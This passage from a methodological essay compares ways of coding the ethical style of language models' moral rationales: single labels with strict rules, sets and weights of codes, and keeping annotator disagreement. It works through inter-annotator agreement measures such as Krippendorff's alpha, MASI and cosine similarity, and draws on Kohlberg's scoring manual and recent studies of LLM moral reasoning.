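The coefficient is hard to interpret without an account of how the annotators worked. Krippendorff, as Artstein and Poesio summarise him, requires at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Long-standing collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree through shared knowledge of the project rather than through the codebook. Annotators can settle disputes to produce final codes, but they must save their original codes first, because agreement after discussion doesn't show how well the codebook works on its own. High agreement also doesn't prove that the codes are correct, since annotators can share a mistaken reading.

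For a study that assigns each rationale one dominant style, a useful report would contain:

- the codebook, the number and background of the annotators, and how many rationales they coded independently;
- the number of missing codes, and whether annotators could skip a rationale;
- percent agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, each with a 95% interval that allows for repeated runs;
- the full confusion table for each pair of annotators, with agreement and the number of uses for every code;
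- the same figures for each dilemma, at least where one code dominates;
- the threshold the researchers chose in advance, and the conclusion it was meant to support.

A report can include AC1 or PABAK alongside alpha when the codes are skewed, as long as it gives the number of codes used in the formula. Publishing the original codes as well would let others calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

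## The case for one label per explanation, assigned by strict rules

When two annotators assign the same label to only 60% of rationales, moral explanations may be too mixed for a single label, or the annotators may not have been told how to label a mixed one. Supporters of strict single-label coding attribute the disagreement to the missing instructions. They would still require one label per explanation, but they would write a rule for choosing between competing codes and revise the codebook until trained annotators agree.

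### Why a single label is worth the trouble

With one code per rationale, every rationale has the same influence on the moral profile. When annotators can tick several codes, a rationale with more ticks can have more influence. Suppose a model writes ten rationales, nine of them purely deontological, and the tenth mentions six other kinds of reason. Coded by dominant style, the model is 90% deontological. If the shares are calculated from ticks, as in Machidon and colleagues' formula, the tenth rationale alone lowers deontology's share to 9 of 15, or 60%. Counting ticks also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because some models write longer explanations than others.

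Short labels also make results readable. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put five dilemmas to eight models and condensed their rationales into categories including harm minimisation, direct killing and fairness, so a reader can take in all the results at once. Several of these categories name the reason a model gave rather than the moral theory behind it, which leaves the annotator less to guess.

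Supporters also argue that a mixed rationale usually contains one deciding reason. An engineer who writes "rules matter, but I can't let fifty people die" mentions rules only to set them aside. Coding the explanation equally as deontology and utilitarianism would misrepresent it. Even Samway and colleagues, who allow several codes, ask their judge model to list considerations with the most relevant first. Taking the top item from each list would produce a dominant style. However, the prompt does not define relevance, so the judge model has no set rule for ranking them.

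A missing rule can also make careful annotators disagree. If one always codes the first reason in a text and another always codes the last, each is consistent, but their labels will still differ on many mixed rationales, even though they may agree on what the text means. A one-sentence rule in the codebook about which reason to code would remove these mismatches.

### How psychologists scored moral interviews

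The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg worked on a similar problem with human explanations. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Interviewers asked people what Heinz should do and why. Annotators sorted the reasons into stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through pleasing others and upholding the law, to self-chosen universal principles.

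Anne Colby and Kohlberg published the final scoring method in 1987. Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, describe its 17 steps. The annotator divides the interview into separate judgments (steps 1 to 6), matches each judgment with standard ones in a manual (steps 7 to 14), and turns the matches into a stage score (steps 15 to 17). The score can be a single stage or a combination, so someone moving from stage 3 to stage 4 might have stage 3 as the major stage and stage 4 as the minor one.

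The method separates the topic of a reason from its structure. Someone who cares about the law because it maintains social order is reasoning at Kohlberg's stage 4, while someone who worries about going to jail is at stage 2. An annotator who looked only for the word "law" would confuse the two. In two experiments, teachers using guides to the stages scored only 51% and 44% of statements correctly, and further analysis indicated that the content of the statements was influencing their scoring.

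Elm and Weber report that the method's reliability correlations are well within accepted limits. But high correlations don't show that annotators chose the same stage. If one annotator always scored exactly one stage higher than the other, their scores would correlate perfectly without ever matching. Theo Dawson's *Layers of Structure*, published by the Jean Piaget Society, gives agreement figures from a study in which eight experts scored up to 42 interview excerpts while explaining their decisions aloud. The two who used Kohlberg's method and a related one for ideas about the good life were always within one level of each other, and were within half a level 88.2% of the time.

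Those figures are good, but they do not transfer directly to ethical styles, which have no order and therefore no near misses. Also, both experts had studied with Kohlberg and helped develop the scoring systems, and they worked without consulting the manual. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence of how well newcomers would agree using only the written instructions.

The manual's history better supports the idea that disagreement can reveal an unfinished codebook. Kohlberg's team began with a sequence of stages drawn partly from moral philosophy and revised it as they collected more interviews. Earlier versions of the scoring relied more on particular philosophical ideas and, according to Dawson, failed to match how people developed, so the team had to rework the criteria. To build the final manual, they analysed seven sets of interviews from Kohlberg's long-running study of boys, gave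 each interview an overall score after intensive discussion, and used the boys' answers as examples.

Even the final manual worked less well at some lower levels. Dawson and a colleague compared Kohlberg's scores for 637 interviews with scores from a second system, based on how abstract the ideas are and how the argument connects them. The two scores were within half a level of each other 84% to 89% of the time at the higher levels, but only 50% to 61% of the time at two lower levels. Dawson attributes much of this disagreement to the manual's examples, because Kohlberg's youngest participants were already 10, too old to supply good examples of the earliest reasoning. A codebook for language models could fail in the same way if its examples came from a few models and another model wrote differently.

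Kohlberg also had a theoretical reason to expect one main stage per person. He thought a person's moral reasoning has a single structure at any given time, so mixtures should appear only during a transition between stages. The psychologist James Rest disagreed and treated moral reasoning as a composite of adjacent stages, so his questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, reports the weight a person gives to the two highest stages as a percentage. Supporters of single-label coding can borrow Kohlberg's procedure but not his theory, because the definitions of deontology and care ethics don't imply that a writer who uses one will stop using the other.

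### Care, justice and the idea of a focus

Carol Gilligan argued that people use two kinds of moral consideration, justice and care, and criticised Kohlberg's theory as biased against women. *Two Perspectives* (Lyons, 1983) tested her claims using interviews with children, adolescents and adults of both sexes. Lyons developed two coding schemes from the interviews, one for how people describe themselves in relation to others and one for the considerations they use in moral decisions.

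The considerations scheme is the closer precedent for coding rationales. It identifies kinds of consideration, so one answer can contain both justice and care. Labeling the whole answer as mainly one or the other then requires a rule for combining them.

Gilligan and Jane Attanucci took up that problem in *Two Moral Orientations* (1988), where they asked whether people focus on one orientation. In a later account of the study, quoted in *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, Gilligan says that half of the male medical students used only justice and half used both justice and care. About a third of the women used only justice.

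"Justice only" is a strict category because a single care consideration disqualifies an answer. A share threshold is less strict. If the codebook requires a 75% share for a focus, an answer with seven justice considerations and one care consideration has a justice focus, at 88%, although it is not justice only. Two teams could agree on every consideration and still report very different numbers of mixed answers because they set different thresholds.

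Kohlberg's method and the idea of a focus both separate two tasks that Hota and Jokinen's annotator had to do together. Annotators first identify the individual judgments or considerations, and a rule then turns them into an overall result. This is probably the best way to defend a single label, because readers can see whether a disagreement is about the reasons in the text or about how the rule combines them.

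### Five rules and one bridge

Hota and Jokinen's bridge dilemma shows how much that rule matters. Suppose the fifty people on the collapsing bridge are migrants, and a model recommends cutting the hospital's power even though five patients would die. Its rationale, invented for this example, reads: "I have a duty to protect people. Fifty lives outweigh five. Migrants must not count for less."

The three sentences fit deontology, utilitarianism and justice, in that order, under Hota and Jokinen's seven codes. Samway and colleagues' scheme has only two theories and places egalitarianism under deontology, so the first and third sentences would share a label. The table applies five rules to both schemes, with 75% as an example threshold.

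| Rule for the dominant style | Seven codes | Two theories |
|---|---|---|
| First reason stated | Deontology | Deontology |
| Most reasons | Three-way tie | Deontology (2 of 3 reasons) |
| Most text | Deontology (7 of 17 words) | Deontology (13 of 17 words) |
| Reason that settles the choice | Utilitarianism | Consequentialism |
| At least 75% of reasons, otherwise "mixed" | Mixed | Mixed |

The threshold row would change if annotators counted words instead of reasons. Of the two theories, deontology has 67% of the reasons but 76% of the words, which is just enough to pass the 75% threshold and avoid the "mixed" code. The threshold is therefore incomplete unless the codebook also defines what to count.

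Coding the first reason requires the least interpretation, since annotators only have to agree on which reason comes first and what kind it is. But if the model had put its sentence about migrants first, the same argument would have been coded as justice. Rewording can change the result of a word count just as easily. Replacing "I have a duty to protect people" with "I must protect people" barely changes the meaning but removes three words, which leaves justice with the most text, 6 of 14 words.

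Counting reasons avoids this sensitivity to wording, but annotators must agree on where one reason ends and another begins. If a model wrote "fifty lives outweigh five, and fifty families would grieve," annotators might count one utilitarian reason or two. Counting also gives a passing remark the same weight as the main argument.

The rule of labeling an explanation by its deciding reason comes closest to what "dominant style" is supposed to mean. An annotator can apply it by removing one sentence at a time and asking whether the recommendation still follows. The duty to protect people covers both the migrants and the patients, so it is not a reason to favor either group. Equal treatment of migrants does not settle the choice by itself either. Without the comparison of fifty with five, the rationale gives no reason to prefer the bridge.

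If each migrant counted for less than a tenth of a patient, fifty migrants would count for less than five patients, and the recommendation would reverse. With any smaller discount, the bridge would still be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the numbers, and the sentence about treating migrants equally matters only as a safeguard against an extreme form of prejudice.

Even so, another annotator could reasonably choose deontology. Cutting the power kills patients, and the model may cite its duty as the reason to intervene at all. The numbers are its reason to favour the bridge. If annotators must code "the reason that settles the choice", the codebook needs to specify whether that means the choice to act or the choice of whom to save.

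Some explanations have no single deciding reason, however carefully annotators read them. An explanation might say that the maid of honour should tell the bride because silence would hurt her and because friends owe each other the truth. If either reason would be enough on its own, the recommendation still holds when one is removed, so neither counts as decisive under the test. In other explanations, two reasons are both needed, so removing either one defeats the recommendation and both count as decisive.

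A rationale can also discuss a dilemma without choosing an action. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, several models at first declined to endorse an action, and the researchers pressed them for a clear answer. Text written before that answer may give a balanced list of considerations but no deciding reason. A codebook should specify whether annotators read the initial analysis, the later justification or both.

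Supporters can reply that researchers could keep the single label and add a fallback for these cases. Annotators could code the deciding reason where the text identifies one and use "mixed" where it does not. Phrases such as "above all" or "even if the numbers were equal" would help them identify the deciding reason. This rule is sensible but requires more judgment than finding the first sentence, so annotators will probably agree less often. But the rule with the highest agreement could have little to do with what the researchers wanted to know.

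### Training, pilot rounds and adjudication

Strict rules do not help much until annotators have practised applying them. A team can begin by training annotators on rationales with worked answers, including difficult ones such as the bridge example. Each answer should explain why the competing codes were rejected, because an example that only illustrates justice may leave annotators unsure what to do when justice and duty appear together.

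The annotators then code a pilot set independently. The team checks which codes they confused, discusses the cases and revises the codebook. If most mismatches are between virtue and care, the team might add a rule that loyalty counts as care when the writer stresses a friend's needs and as virtue when the writer stresses the kind of person they should be. The next pilot needs new rationales because annotators will remember the cases they discussed.

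Once the codebook is stable, the team freezes it, and the annotators independently code a fresh sample that represents the full set. The team calculates the agreement coefficient from this sample alone. Including the pilot rationales would make the coefficient partly reflect earlier drafts of the rules or the annotators' memory of past discussions.

Annotators discuss their disagreements after the team has calculated agreement. If two annotators match on 70 of 100 rationales and then settle the other 30 by talking, their final codes match on all 100, but perhaps only because one of them deferred to the other as the senior researcher.

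It was reasonable for Kohlberg's team to talk through hard cases when they scored the interviews used to build the manual, because they were trying to establish good examples. Testing whether other people can follow the manual is a separate task that requires annotators who have not already discussed and agreed on the answers.

When a third person adjudicates the remaining disputes, their decisions can also change the moral profile. If the 70 matches consist of 35 deontological and 35 utilitarian rationales, and all 30 mismatches are between those two codes, the final deontology share could be anything from 35% to 65%, depending on the adjudicator. A study should report how the adjudicator resolved the disputes, because if almost all of them went to one code, the profile reflects the adjudicator's reading as well as the models' explanations.

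### When agreement is only a convention

Training can raise agreement without making the codes more accurate. Two annotators who always code the first reason will give the bridge rationale the same label, but their agreement does not show that duty was the model's main reason.

Dawson found that experts can agree closely on scores but reach them in different ways. In one excerpt, a person said that a good life would be richer with education because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight experts put this excerpt at the same level, but one considered what "richer life" and "open mind" meant, another noticed that the speaker saw education as adding to life without transforming it, and others analysed the logical form of the argument.

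The experts trained in Kohlberg's approach and the six who used the more formal system came within one level of each other 97.6% of the time on average. Dawson thinks they agreed because both methods detect the same underlying structure. This is plausible for stages, because more complex arguments tend to use more abstract ideas. The study also found that some of the most experienced scorers became "a bit 'lazy'" and relied on features they had learned to associate with a level. Annotators of ethical style could take a similar shortcut by treating every use of "duty" as deontology, and their agreement would be high as long as they all did this.

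Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scale undervalued reasoning based on care. One of the experts in Dawson's study scored an excerpt at stage 3 because its central concern was care. Annotators could apply that criterion consistently, but even high agreement would not answer Gilligan's objection. Elm and Weber cite several studies that support using Kohlberg's theory for both sexes, and these are relevant to the objection because they test the theory itself.

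Defenders of strict coding can fairly reply that many useful measurements depend on conventions. If a study reports that 60% of a model's rationales begin with a deontological reason, the result is clear and other researchers can reproduce it. It is also more informative than a vague judgment about the model's moral character, which different people would make differently. The convention becomes misleading only when researchers drop the definition and say that the model is 60% deontological.

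Supporters of strict rules can also point out that researchers cannot test a label's validity until people can assign it consistently. One useful test is then to reorder the sentences of a rationale, or reword them without changing the argument, and give the two versions to different annotators. A label for the deciding reason should usually stay the same. If it does not, the annotators are probably responding to position or vocabulary. A second test could change the facts by putting five people on the bridge and fifty patients in the hospital. A model that had based its choice on numbers should then reverse its recommendation. This would test whether the stated reason drove the choice, which agreement about the text cannot establish.

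### What goes into the "mixed" code

A "mixed" code can raise agreement by removing the difficult decisions, even if it seems the honest label when no style dominates. Suppose two annotators agree on all of 60 clear explanations and on half of another 40, for an overall agreement of 80%. If the codebook adds a "mixed" code and both annotators use it for all 40, agreement rises to 100%, although they are no better at identifying the dominant style.

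The profile now contains much less information. If 45 of the 60 clear rationales are deontological, dropping the 40 mixed ones gives a deontology share of 75%. Had the annotators assigned each of those 40 a single style, the share could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%. Models that write more balanced explanations would lose more of their rationales, so a comparison of only the clear cases could be unfair to them.

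Annotators may also use the "mixed" code for different reasons. One may choose it when two styles are equally strong, another when the text is confusing, and a third when tired. Hota and Jokinen's "conflict" code adds a further risk, because annotators may confuse unresolved tension with a mixture. The bridge rationale, for example, combines three kinds of reason without any sign of doubt. A codebook that has both codes should reserve "conflict" for writers who express a tension they have not resolved.

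Supporters of strict coding can limit these problems by defining "mixed" as exactly as any other code. To use it, annotators would have to show either that no style reached the threshold or that no single reason decided the choice, and they would have to name the two leading codes. Researchers would report the mixed share for each model and keep those rationales in the total. They could also recalculate the profile twice, assigning each mixed rationale first to one of its leading codes and then to the other. If deontology leads in both versions, the "mixed" code has little effect on the result. If the leading style changes, researchers have no basis for naming one dominant style for the model.

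## The case for recording every reason, with or without weights

Some researchers record every kind of reason they find in a mixed rationale, rather than only the two leading codes. For the wedding rationale that appealed to loyalty and to a friend's well-being, an annotator would enter both virtue and care without deciding which dominates.

The main argument for recording every reason is that forcing annotators to choose one can make them disagree even when they read a text the same way. *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations* (Marchal, Scholman and colleagues, 2022) describes an item with two equally likely interpretations. If two annotators both notice both interpretations but may enter only one, and each picks at random, their labels will match half the time, even though they agree completely about the item.

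The codes an annotator considers reasonable for a rationale form a *response set*. A set may contain two codes because the text contains two separate reasons, or because one reason fits two theories. Marchal and colleagues also distinguish real ambiguity from uncertainty, where an annotator enters two codes because they lack the information to choose. The codebook should specify which of these cases it records.

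### Sixteen types of reason

Samway and colleagues recorded sets of moral reasons on a large scale, using a scheme they call MoralLens. After reading about 100 model responses to their self-driving-car dilemmas, they drew up 16 types of reason, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The consequentialist types include saving the most lives and saving those with the most years left. The deontological types include treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable, obeying the law and choosing at random.

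A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the types present in each response, starting with the most relevant. The May 2025 study covered 425,600 responses from 85 models, and each list contained 1.72 types on average.

For one published response about two homeless people and two executives, the judge model listed four types: equal treatment, help for the underprivileged, protection of the vulnerable and random choice. A forced choice would have kept only one. All four are deontological in this scheme, so the response mixes types within a single theory.

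Storing the detailed types also lets other researchers regroup them. MoralLens classifies saving people for their past contributions as consequentialist. But past contributions are not a consequence of saving someone, and a reader could just as well see this reason as a matter of what people deserve. That reader could move the type to the deontological group and recalculate the results without rereading any responses. Samway and colleagues accept that some of their types could belong to either theory.

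Two graduate students in machine learning checked the judge model's lists on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. One student coded 64 responses. The judge model had a precision of 0.849 against those codes (the share of its listed types that were right) and a recall of 0.854 (the share of the right types that it listed). The other student coded only eight responses, and Cohen's kappa between the two students on those eight was 0.808.

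That kappa is hard to interpret. Kappa is designed for items with one code each, and Samway and colleagues give no formula for applying it to lists. If they treated each of the 16 types as a separate yes-or-no decision, eight responses would yield 128 decisions, and most would be an easy no. If each student entered 14 types in total, kappa would be 0.84 if they shared 12 and 0.76 if they shared 11, so a difference of one shared type changes the result by 0.08.

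### Five ways to count a list

A list of types still has to become a number before anyone can compare models. Samway and colleagues use the consequentialist-deontological gap, which is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share. They compare five ways of counting those shares:

- *Equal*: every type on the list gets one vote.
- *Uniform*: each response has one vote, which its types share equally.
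- *First bias*: the first type gets half a vote, and the rest share the other half.
- *Inverse rank*: the first type gets 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.
- *First only*: the first type gets one vote and the others get nothing.

In the collapsing bridge case, fifty migrants are on the bridge and five patients are in the hospital. A model might write, "Cut the power, because fifty lives outweigh five. Migrants count as much as anyone else, and nobody is more vulnerable than a person on a collapsing bridge." An annotator using MoralLens could list saving the most lives, then equal treatment, then protection of the vulnerable. The first is consequentialist and the other two are deontological.

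| Method | Weights | Consequentialist share | Deontological share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 67% | −0.33 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 67% | −0.33 |
| First bias | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Inverse rank | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 55% | 45% | +0.09 |
| First only | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | +1 |

With the same list of reasons, this response can be classed as mostly deontological, evenly balanced or entirely consequentialist, depending on how the reasons are aggregated. Recording every reason has therefore not removed the need for an aggregation rule.

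The equal and uniform methods differ once there are several responses. If a second response is added whose only type is saving the most lives, the equal method gives two consequentialist and two deontological votes, so the gap is 0. The uniform method gives each response the same total weight, so the gap is +0.33.

Samway and colleagues chose inverse rank because they had told the judge model to order the types by relevance. Inverse rank uses that order, but the exact weights are arbitrary, since a second reason need not be half as important as the first. As they describe the method, it also gives longer lists more influence. The weights for four types add up to 2.08, so the response about the executives counts about twice as much as a response with one type. Dividing each response's weights by their total would make all responses count equally.

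The gap also doesn't show the mixing that the lists were meant to record. It is 0 for a model that combines the two theories equally in every response, and also for one that writes purely consequentialist responses half the time and purely deontological ones the other half. A researcher who has kept the lists can tell these models apart by reporting how many responses combine the two theories. An average gap can also hide differences between kinds of dilemma. For models that reasoned before deciding, the average was 0.052, which looks balanced, but the gap was 0.364 for dilemmas about age and −0.143 for dilemmas about gender.

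### One hundred points for each step

Lists show which reasons a text contains but not how much each one matters, so the second version of this approach gives every code a weight. Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An did this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 1,200 moral scenarios to GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and had each model reason in four steps: name the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment.

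For every step, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (defensibility to everyone affected) and contractarianism (rules that benefit all parties).

Over 14,384 steps, the leading framework received an average of 36 points out of 100. It received more than 50 points in only 8% of steps and 30 or fewer in nearly half of them. A single label would have discarded an average of about 64 points per step.

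Huang and colleagues then reduced each step to its leading framework and counted how often that framework changed from one step to the next. It changed in 57.7% of transitions for GPT-5, 56.7% for Llama and 55.4% for Qwen. Only 16% to 18% of the four-step sequences kept the same leading framework throughout.

This count ignores the weights. If deontology leads utilitarianism 30 points to 28 at one step and trails 28 to 30 at the next, each weight has changed by only two points, but this counts as one switch. A change from 60–10 to 10–60 also counts as one switch, although each weight changes by 50 points.

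Such narrow leads are common in the 18 sequences the paper prints as examples. In 43 of their 72 steps, the top two frameworks are within five points of each other, and in 12 steps they tie for first. In these examples, the framework listed first wins the tie.

One of these examples is Qwen's reasoning about a cashier whose coworker wants to chat while a customer is waiting. Utilitarianism receives 30 points at all four steps, while deontology receives 25, 30, 25 and 45. The tie at the second step goes to deontology, so the leader changes three times and the paper labels the sequence unstable. If the tie had gone to utilitarianism, the leader would have changed only once.

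Five of the nine sequences that supposedly switch at every step include a switch that depends on a tie. Ties can also make a sequence look stable. One GPT-5 example counts as deontological throughout, although utilitarianism ties with deontology at the last three steps. All these sequences don't show how often ties affect the full results, because Huang and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

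Measuring the number of points moved would avoid the problem. This measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in all five scores. For the cashier, 10 points move after the first step, 15 after the second and 25 after the third, a gradual shift towards deontology. The judge model should also score each step twice, because points that move between two scorings of the same text are noise.

The switches may still capture something real. Huang and colleagues used persuasive messages to challenge judgments from 20 sequences that kept the same dominant style and 20 that switched, all from Llama and Qwen. The models changed their judgment in 88% of trials for sequences that switched and 68% for those that did not. The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence because it treats the 120 trials as independent, although each sequence supplied three.

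The judge model also rated the switches as far less justified than human annotators did. Three graduate annotators called the switch justified in 94.4% of their 90 judgments, many of which were about the same transitions. The judge model scored how well each sequence justified its switches, from 0 to 1, and the averages were about 0.19. But sequences without a switch automatically received a 1, and excluding them lowers the average to between 0.01 and 0.03.

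### Agreement between sets

Ordinary kappa can't tell a partial match from a complete mismatch. For response sets, the simplest alternative is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of codes the two annotators share divided by the number that either of them used:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Passonneau (2006) proposed a stricter measure in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. MASI multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one set contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. Leaving out a code therefore lowers the score less than replacing it with a different one.

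The table shows four invented rationales that two annotators have coded.

| Rationale | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deontology, utilitarianism | Deontology, utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Deontology | Deontology, utilitarianism | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Care, virtue | Care, justice | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Care | Care | 1 | 1 |

To correct for chance, researchers can subtract either measure from 1 to get a distance, and use that distance in Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − D/Dₑ. D is now the average distance between the two sets for the same rationale. Dₑ is the average distance between any two of the eight sets in the table, whichever rationale they belong to. With MASI, D is 0.39 and Dₑ is 0.77, so alpha is 0.49.

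Other distances give very different results for the same eight sets:

| What counts as agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Identical sets only | 0.42 |
| MASI | 0.49 |
| Jaccard | 0.60 |
| Any shared code | 1.00 |

A study that reports an alpha for sets must therefore state which distance it used. Researchers should choose the distance based on how they will use the codes. If they plan to keep only codes that both annotators entered, a distance that counts any shared code as agreement may be enough. If they want to report how often care and virtue occur together, they need a stricter distance.

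*Per-code kappa* measures agreement on each code separately, based on whether each annotator entered it. In the example, kappa is 1 for deontology and care, 0.50 for utilitarianism, and 0 for virtue and justice. Four rationales are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation shows where a codebook needs work, which a single alpha does not. But kappa is unstable for rare codes, and a scheme with 16 types will have several of them.

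Another approach divides one vote among an annotator's codes and applies a modified kappa to the fractions. Marchal and colleagues point out that this penalizes annotators for entering two codes even when they enter the same two. If both choose deontology and utilitarianism, each code gets 0.5 of each annotator's vote, and the observed agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. This makes sense if the annotators are unsure which code is correct, but not if both think that the text contains both reasons.

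### Agreement between weights

When annotators divide points, each rationale has a list of scores, and researchers can compare two lists p and q with *cosine similarity*:

cosine = Σ p(c) × q(c) / (√Σ p(c)² × √Σ q(c)²)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the scores have the same proportions and 0 when the annotators give points to entirely different codes. Suppose one annotator gives five codes 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, and another gives them 30, 40, 20, 10 and 0. The cosine is 0.97, although the annotators would name different dominant styles. If the second annotator reverses the first annotator's scores, giving 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the cosine falls to 0.33.

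*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the scores as probability distributions:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(c) × log(p(c) / q(c))

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. It becomes infinite if one annotator gives no points to a code that the other uses, as happens with the reversed list. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two and taking the mean of the results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.01 for the first pair of annotators and 0.48 for the reversed pair.

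Krippendorff's alpha can also use a distance between weights. Half the sum of the absolute differences is a good choice because it is easy to explain as the number of points one annotator would have to move to match the other.

### What a score of 0.86 is worth

Agreement scores for sets and weights often look high even when annotators agree about very little. If two annotators each choose three of seven codes at random, they will share at least one code 89% of the time, so an overlap rate of 0.86 would be slightly worse than chance. Their average Jaccard overlap would be only 0.30, so a score of 0.86 on that measure would be far better than chance.

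Marchal and colleagues use simulation to estimate E, the agreement expected by chance. For each annotator, they draw random sets of codes, preserving how often that annotator uses each code and how often they enter one code or two. They then calculate the overlap between annotators' sets, repeat the procedure many times and take the average as E.

In the simulated data with five equally common codes, annotators who always entered two codes shared at least one of them 70% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, an overlap of 90% was therefore equivalent to about 75% agreement on single labels, and an overlap of 60% was worse than chance.

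Cosine similarity has the same problem when the points are widely spread. Huang and colleagues had three annotators divide 100 points among the five frameworks and compared the results with the judge model's scores. The mean cosine was 0.859, which they present as validation of the scores. This measures agreement between the annotators and the judge model, not among the annotators themselves.

An annotator could match the cosine of 0.859 without reading the texts. Giving 20 points to every framework at each of the 72 published steps would produce an average cosine of 0.89 with the judge model. Comparing the judge model's scores for one step with its scores for another step chosen at random gives a cosine of about 0.81. If that is the chance level, 0.859 is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

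These baselines are approximate because the 72 steps are not the ones the annotators scored. They are probably not far off, since the leading framework averages 34.5 points in the published steps and 36 in the full data. Huang and colleagues could calculate the exact baseline from their files. They already used a similar baseline elsewhere in the paper, when they tried to predict the framework scores from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen and compared their predictions with always guessing the average scores for the step.

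*Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) also reports high cosines between responses from the same model, but gives no cosines between responses from different models. The study scored 90 responses from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B on eleven ethical frameworks, using keyword lists and similarity to example sentences for each theory. Average cosines within each model were between 0.89 and 0.93, which Mahajan takes as a sign of consistency. If responses from different models also had cosines of about 0.9, the high values would come from the scoring method and not from any stable moral outlook. The spread of scores across frameworks did not differ significantly between the three models, so this possibility is worth checking.

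### Too many ticks, false precision and untidy results

Critics of multiple codes expect annotators to tick too many. When there is no penalty for extra codes, an annotator may add every theory that a text brings to mind, and people differ in how readily they do this. The risk applies to human annotators who can tick several moral principles, as Machidon and colleagues' could, and also to judge models. In one MoralLens example, a response favours two ordinary men over two criminals to protect innocent life. The judge model listed random choice as a second type, although nothing in the response suggests it.

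The opposite error also occurs. Another response gives two reasons for preferring two men to two boys: the men have contributed more, and they supposedly have a longer life expectancy. The judge model listed only the past contributions.

Researchers can reduce both errors by requiring annotators to mark the words that support each code. This makes it easy to spot a code with no supporting words or a sentence with no code. Reporting the average number of codes each annotator enters per rationale would also help. If one annotator averages 1.5 and another averages 3, the instructions probably leave too much to the annotators' judgment.

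The codebook must also specify how to code a reason that the writer mentions and then overrides. In another response, a model chose to save five doctors over five homeless people because of the doctors' future work, while conceding that the homeless people's lives were equally valuable. The judge model did not list equal treatment as a reason. That is correct if the list should contain only reasons that support the choice, rather than every reason in the text. Annotators could record overridden reasons under a separate heading, which would answer the objection that multiple codes make "rules matter, but I can't let fifty people die" look half deontological.

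Another objection to weights is that nobody can tell 32 points of virtue from 30. The judge model's scores support this objection. In 66 of the 72 published steps, every score is a multiple of five, so the scale is coarser than it looks. It's also unclear what the points measure. An annotator might base them on the amount of text, the importance of the reason or their own confidence in the code. Two annotators who used different bases would disagree even if they understood the rationale the same way.

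With a fixed total, a framework can also lose points merely because another gains some. Huang and colleagues also scored the steps with a slightly different list of frameworks, rating each one separately from 0 to 100. On this scale, consequentialism averaged 76 and deontology 68 at GPT-5's third step, so both were strongly present. For three of the 12 combinations of model and step, the leading framework differed from the one under the fixed-total method. Either the new list or the new scale could be responsible.

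Defenders of weights can replace the 100-point scale with three levels. Annotators could mark each code as main, supporting or absent, and could mark two codes as main if neither clearly leads. This would still distinguish a central reason from a passing remark, but annotators wouldn't have to justify a two-point difference. It would also have prevented many of the doubtful switches, because a step with a 30–28 split would have two main frameworks both before and after the change.

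The last objection is that the results are harder to summarise. If 60% of a model's rationales contain deontological reasons and 55% contain utilitarian ones, the shares add up to more than 100%, which may confuse readers.

The complaint about presentation is fair, but it gives researchers little reason to discard the data. They can publish a simple profile and keep the full sets of reasons for anyone who wants to check a code's error rate or try another rule. Anyone can take a single label from a ranked list but would have to reread the rationales to recover the other reasons from that label.

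Supporters of strict coding are still right that someone has to choose the counting rule. If researchers choose it after seeing the results, five counting methods give them five chances to find the profile they hoped for. They should fix the main method in advance and report at least one contrasting method beside it, such as first only beside uniform. For the bridge response, they would print +1 next to −0.33, which would show readers that its ethical label depends on the counting method.

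## The case for keeping annotators' disagreement as data

Annotators still disagree when they can give a rationale several codes. One annotator may code the wedding rationale as both care and virtue, and another as care alone. Strict coders try to reduce such differences, but supporters of *perspectivism* want to keep them. They argue that annotators may read a text about morality differently because they hold different moral views, and that a majority label discards the views of outvoted annotators.

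### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) propose that people who build datasets keep annotators' disagreement, rather than follow the usual practice of treating the majority label as the truth. They argue that the majority can be wrong about complex items, that some items belong in several categories, and that a single label makes the majority's opinion look like an objective fact. They extend the argument to medicine, where pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25. They concede that keeping every label costs more, fits poorly with standard machine-learning methods and leaves no agreed answer to test a model against.

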